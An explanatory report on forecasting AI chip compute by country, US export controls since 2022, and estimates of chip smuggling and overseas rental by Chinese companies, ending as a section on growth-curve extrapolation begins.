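# Forecasting the spread of AI chips and the effects of export controls

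## What is being forecast, and what the export controls restrict

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. Forecasters try to estimate how much of it a given country or company will have by a given date. That depends on chip designers, factories and buyers, but also on governments, which can restrict sales through export controls. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a good or technology may go to certain places or buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send its most capable AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls.

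Chips matter because a developer trains a large model by running the same few kinds of arithmetic on thousands of them at once, often for months, and then needs more chips to serve the model's users. Governments also see a military side. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest of the chip rules, the stated dangers include better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The text has "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.)

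### Why a government can control the supply

Very few companies can make these chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest. All four rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data, and nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, and its own foundries, but those foundries don't have ASML's best machines.

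Export controls can require a licence at any of these points. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to factories abroad, so a chip made in Taiwan can be covered because its production relied on US technology or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) widened that reach and put HBM under control. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the aim is to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

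*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also imposes duties on foundries. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips, and so need a licence, unless it has approved or authorised their designer. To overcome this presumption, the foundry or packaging company must show that the chips are not data-centre chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has since narrowed the ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

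### Units for counting chips

The number of chips is a poor measure of compute because one chip may be many times faster than another. Forecasters therefore convert chip counts to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H20, a slower chip it designed for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion. One H20 is therefore 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 H20s are about 1,500.

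BIS's rules state their limits in the agency's own unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The November 2026 rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the same limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips", so each of those must count for roughly 2.3 H100s. Some analysts now use the B300-equivalent, which is based on the newer Nvidia B300. One B300 is worth about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, depending on the version, so comparing forecasts without converting between the units can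 give a result that is off by more than a factor of two.

Both units measure only peak arithmetic speed. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and so counts as one H100-equivalent, although its memory is larger and faster. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100. Memory speed is often the bottleneck when a model is answering users, so the H20's rating of 0.15 H100-equivalents undervalues it for that job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows for this by setting separate ceilings on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second).

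### Whose compute it is

Suppose an American cloud company installs 50,000 H100s in a data centre in Malaysia and a Chinese developer rents all of them. An analyst would count the chips as Malaysian if classifying them by location, American if by ownership, and Chinese if by use, meaning the company that runs work on them. If the world had a million H100s, the choice of definition would determine which of the three countries was credited with these chips, which make up 5% of the total.

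The example is close to what happened. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving any hardware or software. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Those are spoken estimates from an industry analyst, but trade patterns are consistent with them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten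 importers of AI chips.

China's compute is much larger when counted by use than by location. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If a third of the compute Chinese companies use is abroad, China's compute by use is about one and a half times its compute by location. Smuggled chips are difficult to count for a different reason, which is that lawful export records do not show them in China. They get there by diversion, the sending of controlled chips to a buyer or country for which no licence was given.

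Export controls can also depend on who owns the buyer. Before November 2026, the US required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counted as Chinese. BIS also restricts particular companies, which it names on a separate list called the Entity List. In September 2025, it extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the extension in November during trade negotiations with China (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

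Forecasters also have to specify whether they are predicting the stock of chips or the yearly additions to it. The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start, plus additions, minus the chips that owners retire. For example, a country might have 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and, without a new control, add 600,000 in the coming year and retire none. If the control halves the additions, the country ends the year with 1,300,000 instead of 1,600,000. The control has cut additions by 50% and the year-end stock by 19%, and an analyst could correctly report either number as its effect.

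### The American rules since 2022

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). One of its tests was the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. BIS ended this workaround a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the new test as performance density, which is processing performance relative to the area of the chip. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new threshold. BIS restricted the H20 in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia, so forecasters won't find an H20 rule in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules.

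The most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that it sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the most favoured one, and limited how many chips certain data-centre operators could receive in each country. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half.

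| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | Performance density replaces link speed as a test; licences for 43 countries; more chipmaking equipment under control | Mondaq |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on HBM; further controls on chipmaking tools and foreign-made goods | Squire Patton Boggs |
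| January 2025 | Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion: worldwide licences and limits by country; BIS announces its rescission in May 2025 | Mondaq |
| January 2025 | Customer checks for foundries and packaging companies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20; in July the government tells Nvidia that it will grant licences | Letter to Nvidia and company statements; no published rule |
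| 29 September 2025 | Entity List restrictions reach companies that listed firms own by half or more; suspended in November 2025 for one year | Swanson |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, with a cap on volume | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 16 November 2026 (in force 19 November) | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries; formal end of the Framework | Bureau of Industry and Security |

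Excluding minor corrections, the rules have changed eleven times in the little over four years since the first one. Seven of the changes tightened them and four loosened them. The rules will probably change again within the period of a two-year forecast of Chinese compute, and it is hard to predict whether they will become tighter or looser.

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China. It now judges each application on its merits, provided that the exporter certifies several things, including that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000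 H200s to American customers, it could ship at most 400,000 to China and Macau, so the limit depends on American sales of an ageing chip. The relaxed rule applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example.

Before the November 2026 rule, the controls depended on the chip's destination and the buyer's nationality. The new rule also restricts who can use the chips. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Sites that share work over a network are counted together. A data centre that bought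 its chips lawfully also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. The rule is unusual because it applies to chips already delivered, while most export controls only slow the supply of new ones.

There are two large exceptions. Chinese companies may still rent chips that run only commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent company, as long as the exporter reports each month what it sent, how much and to whom. These reports will give BIS a record of where the chips are and who owns them, which outside forecasters can only estimate. Holland & Knight's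 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the places that now need a licence, with an exception for preapproved entities.

It is uncertain how firmly the rule will hold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale note that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it lacked that authority. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered such rentals all along, but Morrison Foerster consider this contestable. The administration also seems divided. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale take as a sign that agencies disagreed about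 whether to issue the rule at all.

### Beijing's part

The Chinese government also decides which chips its companies may import, so a chip with an American export licence may still not reach a Chinese data centre. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September it told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing has a reason to block purchases even when its companies want the chips, because orders placed with Nvidia take business away from Huawei.

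China can also retaliate by restricting its own exports. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026, the day after Washington released the rule on data centres, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The ministry had also protested in June over an earlier American move to close what Washington termed "regulatory loopholes", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Its first decision after the November threat, a week later, was to extend its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. A researcher at the ministry told reporters that China was being patient and still had "many options", so this conciliatory step is weak evidence about what Beijing will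 do once the American deadline passes in February.

### How forecasters state what they expect

A probability forecast estimates how likely an event is. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 President Trump suggested the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. A forecaster might put the chance of a first licence for these sales before 2029 at 40%. One outcome is weak evidence of whether 40% was a good estimate, since events with that probability should happen four times in ten.

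The chance that a chip reaches a Chinese buyer lawfully is the chance that Washington grants a licence multiplied by the chance that Beijing permits the import given that Washington has granted one. If the first is 40% and the second is 50%, the result is 20%. A forecaster cannot estimate the second probability without considering the first, because Beijing may be more willing to refuse a chip that Washington offers on humiliating terms, or more eager to accept one while Huawei is short of supply.

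A forecaster gives a spread of possible values for a quantity, such as the number of H100-equivalents in use by Chinese companies at the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and has a 90% chance of being inside the 90% interval, usually with a 5% chance on each side. A forecast might have a median of 4 million and a 90% interval from 2 million to 9 million. The interval extends further above the median than below it because compute grows by multiplication, so an error in the growth rate compounds from year to year.

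The Hindustan Times reports the Institute for Progress's forecast of "nearly a third" as a single number without an interval. The forecast is of the share by use at the end of 2027. It predates the rule on overseas data centres, so it now describes what would happen if the United States did not enforce that rule.

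## Estimating where the chips are now

A forecast of how much compute Chinese companies will have in 2027 begins with how much they have today. No one publishes a full count. Nvidia reports its revenue but not where every chip ends up, and cloud companies don't disclose how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. So researchers have to estimate the total, and many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Its researchers work from chip companies' accounts, reports of who bought the chips, customs records, and lists of known data centres.

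### Sales, from company accounts

The basic method is to divide revenue from chip sales by the price per chip. AMD doesn't publish how many AI chips it sells, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from the company's disclosure that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. The paper splits that revenue between quarters and models, using launch dates and remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. AMD's main AI chip that year sold for roughly $10,000 to $15,000. At those prices, the $1.8 billion assigned to the last quarter would buy 120,000 to 180,000 chips if AMD had sold only that model. Price is only one of several uncertain inputs, so the paper uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every input, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times to get a distribution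 of results.

The method used for AMD doesn't carry over directly to Google or Amazon. Google buys its AI chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, which took in $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year. Broadcom's managers attribute 65% to 70% of such revenue to custom processors, which gives $8 billion to $8.5 billion. You et al. estimate Google's part of that sum and divide it by a chip price based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips rather than selling them, so it has no sales revenue from them to divide. The researchers instead count about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, and judge that these are about half of the total. They therefore estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the uncertainty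 about that share amounts to some 330,000 H100-equivalents in either direction.

For Huawei, You and colleagues rely on other analysts' counts, which disagree. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025 and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. They suspect that Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had also been using TSMC processors and imported memory. They settle on about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Commerce's count would equal only about 160,000 H100-equivalents even if every chip were the faster of Huawei's two models. That is far below the interval, which therefore makes little allowance for the chance that they trusted the wrong analysts.

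Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers from 2024. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese designer, but not the other small Chinese makers, which are individually minor but more significant together. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count China's chips from every source, Chinese designers other than Huawei have supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of all Chinese-made compute.

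Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running in data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and that the chips can then take weeks or months to start running. The chip designers' combined sales from 2022 to the end of 2025 come to about 20 million H100-equivalents. That total soon goes out of date, because new compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of all sales in those four years.

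### Ownership

The researchers estimate who owns the chips by dividing sales among buyers, using chip companies' disclosures, buyers' capital spending, press reports of large purchases, and industry analysts' estimates. Chinese buyers are easier to identify than most because nearly all of the H20s and similar export-compliant chips from Nvidia and AMD went to China. The researchers also put Huawei's chips in the Chinese category.

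Using this method, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the five, and their share had been falling.

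The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which are counted under whoever bought them from Nvidia. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it. By this definition, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute, although they run some of the largest workloads in the world. A significant minority of the chips is in the category "Other", which covers every buyer that the researchers can't assign to the large cloud companies, the main AI developers or China.

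Shares are more certain than totals in this kind of data. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than the researchers think, then Microsoft and Meta probably both own more than estimated, and the comparison between them hardly changes. Because of such shared errors, two companies' uncertainty intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which owns more.

### Customs records

Customs data show which countries chips go to, regardless of who owns them. If a country makes no AI chips, the number it adds each year is its imports minus its re-exports. For example, if Malaysia imports 100,000 chips and sends 60,000 on to other countries inside finished servers, it has added 40,000. Re-exports have to be subtracted because an AI chip can cross several borders between the foundry in Taiwan and its final data centre, and adding up imports alone would count it each time. For China, an analyst must also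 add the chips that Chinese companies make at home. Customs forms describe goods in broad categories, such as computers and their parts, so an analyst also has to estimate how much of each category is AI hardware and how much compute that hardware provides per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 finding by Epoch's researchers that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's domestically made chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. The share for the whole period is close to the 2025 share because the early years added little to the total.

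China received 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the compute, so the average chip sent there was at most about half as fast as the average chip sent elsewhere. Counting chips without converting them to H100-equivalents would nearly double the estimate of China's share of compute.

Customs records can't show who uses a chip after it arrives or whether it is still in service. They also depend on exporters and importers making honest declarations.

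### Lists of computing clusters

A cluster is a group of chips that work together, usually at one site. To build a list of clusters, researchers search company announcements and news reports, check satellite images where they can, and estimate how many chips each site holds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) analyzed one such list and found that about three-quarters of the listed clusters' total performance was in the United States and 15% was in China.

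A list of data centres is useful because each entry is a particular place that other researchers can check. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a list can be far from complete. Epoch AI notes that its list of the largest data centres includes only a minority of the world's compute.

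Poor coverage distorts national shares only if it is worse for some countries than for others, and it probably is worse for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. If the list's coverage rate for China were half its rate for other countries, correcting for this would double China's 15 points to 30, against 85 for the rest of the world, and raise its share to 26%. Nobody knows the true correction, so a cluster list is better evidence about individual sites than about national shares.

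### Why the shares differ

| Evidence | What it counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Chips by the company that owns them | Sales to the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies only) | Just over 5% |
| Customs | Chips by the country they ended up in | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Clusters | Known clusters by location | Published April 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

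The American figures in the first two rows agree largely by coincidence. The owner figure includes chips in data centres that the five companies run in Europe and Asia, and it excludes chips in America that belong to anyone else. The customs figure leaves out those overseas data centres but includes chips in America whoever owns them.

The two estimates of China's share, 5% by ownership and 10% from customs data, also use different definitions. That alone can't explain the gap, because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. Differences in how the estimates count smuggled chips may explain more. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total. The small Chinese designers missing from the sales data would add roughly another 1%. Including both would raise the ownership estimate to a little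 over 9%. This is only a possible explanation, because it depends on how fully Chinese import records include smuggled chips.

The cluster and customs figures both measure location, so a difference in definitions doesn't explain why the cluster figure is higher. But the cluster figure is older, and the United States has taken a growing share of new compute since it was compiled. It also covers only the clusters that researchers could find. None of the three rows measures compute by use.

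### Smuggled chips: the case list

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It starts with a list of cases from indictments and investigative journalism, excluding attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself.

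Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of it. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China but alleges that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the amount that reached China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has publicly established where they are, and Epoch AI's range for how many reached China starts at zero.

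The list's total could be too high, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be far too low, because the list includes only what investigators and reporters have found. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, gives the same warning about its own tally, which covers six months of government records and counts only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

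### How many cases go undetected

To get from the list to a total, the researchers make two corrections:

total smuggled = alleged compute × share that is real and reached China ÷ share detected

The researchers' median estimate is that about 25% of smuggled chips are detected. They had no chip data to base this on, so they looked at other offences, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. They expect chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. This side of the model gives a median of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the researchers in effect accept a little under half of the alleged 282,000.

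The table shows how much depends on the detection rate.

| Share detected | Total if every allegation is accurate | Total if 130,000 are real and reached China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 520,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |

Lowering the rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total in either column by eight. Epoch AI also reports the range for this rate inconsistently, giving a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. At 60%, the total in the right-hand column would be about 220,000.

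Another weakness of the comparison with tax evasion is that a detection rate for offences counts small and large cases equally, while the calculation needs the share of chips detected. A scheme worth billions of dollars leaves more invoices and involves more people than a sale of a few dozen chips, so investigators are probably more likely to find it. If they have found most of the largest schemes, the share of chips detected could be well above 25% even though most smugglers remain unknown. But a single undetected scheme on the scale of the Supermicro case would raise the total by up to 141,000.

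### The estimate from resellers

The researchers also estimate the total from the market for smuggled chips inside China. They multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The method comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024. This 90% interval fits with two newspaper investigations, which counted more than 70 and nearly 100. The range for sales is much wider, from 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 chips in total. Some buyers arrange their own imports instead. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 82% of the chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, which raises the total to about 144,000. Before this adjustment,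 the lowest values for sellers and sales give about 8,000 chips, and the highest give 1.8 million.

The reseller estimate uses a wider range for the number of sellers in 2025, from 20 to 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year. It also allows for larger sellers from April to July, when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion in those months, which the estimate converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Over both years, the reseller estimate has a median of 700,000, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

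Adding this estimate to the 530,000 from the case list would be wrong, because the two sides of the model estimate the same total. A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the same chip may appear in the evidence on both sides.

### Combining the two

Epoch AI averages the estimates draw by draw, giving more weight to the case list because indictments include specific quantities. The resulting published estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

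The median is close to 700,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail. High draws pull an average up further than low draws can pull it down. For example, if the draws are 500,000 from one distribution and 2 million from the other, their equally weighted average is 1.25 million, although the first draw was ordinary. A very low draw can't lower the average as much, because the amount of smuggling can't be less than zero.

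Averaging also narrows the interval, because an extreme draw from one side is usually averaged with a moderate draw from the other. This is reasonable only if the errors on the two sides are largely unrelated. Someone who thought that only one of the models was right might instead pick one side at random for each draw, which would give an interval from roughly 200,000 to almost 2 million. The choice matters most at the lower end. The case list alone, with its median of 530,000 and lower limit of 180,000, leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the true total is below 300,000, yet the researchers call it almost certain that the total is above that.

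Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the compute in China at the median estimate, and more than half at the upper limit.

### Other estimates of smuggling

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine American controls significantly. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch converted the CNAS figures to this unit.

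| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers moved. CNAS thought that about a third of the 2024 chips were A100s, an older model with less than a third of an H100's speed, while ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 as one H100-equivalent. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were from the newer Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed, and each Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s. The medians for 2025 are closer in numbers of chips, at 216,000 and 280,000.

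A single piece of news can also change these medians substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 for 2025 before the Supermicro case became public and 312,000 afterwards, though no additional chips had entered China in the meantime.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a comparison that doesn't require guessing how much smuggling is detected. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The researchers say the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the Supermicro case, they had converted $2.5 billion to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $17,700 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of their median estimate for all smuggling.

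That conversion assumes that the entire gap consists of AI servers, which the totals alone don't show. Trading partners' records often differ for innocent reasons. One country may file the same goods under a different category, or record them as coming from where they were made rather than from the last port they left. Adding the gap to the 660,000 could also count some chips twice, since the case list may already include them.

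### Rented chips

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which Tencent gained access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents, from a Japanese cloud company. The deal was lawful at the time, but its size is nearly fifty times the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. To reach the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 and removes what isn't available to rent:

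- Taking out sales to China, and to companies that don't offer cloud services, leaves about 16 million.
- Taking out the compute that American AI developers already use at cloud companies leaves about 11 million.
- Sorting through the buyers in Epoch's "Other" category brings the figure down to about 9 million.

King bases the lower bound on rentals that journalists have reported. Reaching 670,000 would take about eighteen deals the size of Tencent's.

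The bounds are so far apart because the upper one counts all the compute for rent, while the lower one counts only what Chinese companies are publicly known to rent. They could be using the full upper amount only if no one elsewhere in the world were renting any. Cloud companies know how much their own Chinese customers rent but don't publish it, so there is little evidence to narrow the range. King thinks the answer is probably near the lower bound if the press reports are accurate. Even that amount would increase the compute available to Chinese companies by over 60%.

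ChinaTalk gives a much narrower range, from 600,000 to 1.8 million, with a median of about 1.03 million. It assigns a range to each known or reported project, the most important being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then multiplies the sum to allow for undiscovered rentals. This multiplier has the same role as the detection rate in the smuggling estimate and is just as hard to check. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would give a figure.

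The November 2026 rule may lead to better records. According to National Law Review, BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own those customers directly or indirectly. The evidence will stay in company files, so outside researchers may not see it, but officials could use it to replace the multiplier with a count.

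### China's compute from all sources

ChinaTalk adds the sources together and reaches a median of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
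| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

About 1.8 million AI chips are inside China, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Including rented chips raises the share to 14%. The owner data give just over 5% for roughly the same date, but they exclude smuggled chips, rented chips and those from smaller Chinese designers, so the estimates can be consistent. A forecaster who starts from 5% will predict a lower share for 2027 than one who starts from 14%, even if both expect the same growth.

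A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their numbers until they had finished, but the writer of this one considers his method less precise and accepts that both may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader's comment under the first article cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

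The choice of unit affects the estimate at least as much as some of the missing data. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the restriction of April 2025, which come to 224,000 H100-equivalents if each counts as 0.15 of an H100. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably worth more than an H100 for running models to answer users. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal imports would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 460,000.

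## Growth curves for national compute

The simplest way to forecast compute is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. This assumes that compute will keep growing at the rate it has so far, and it requires no theory of what chipmakers or governments will do.

### Fitting the line

If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it is:

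C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line with slope log g:

log C(t) = log C₀ + t × log g

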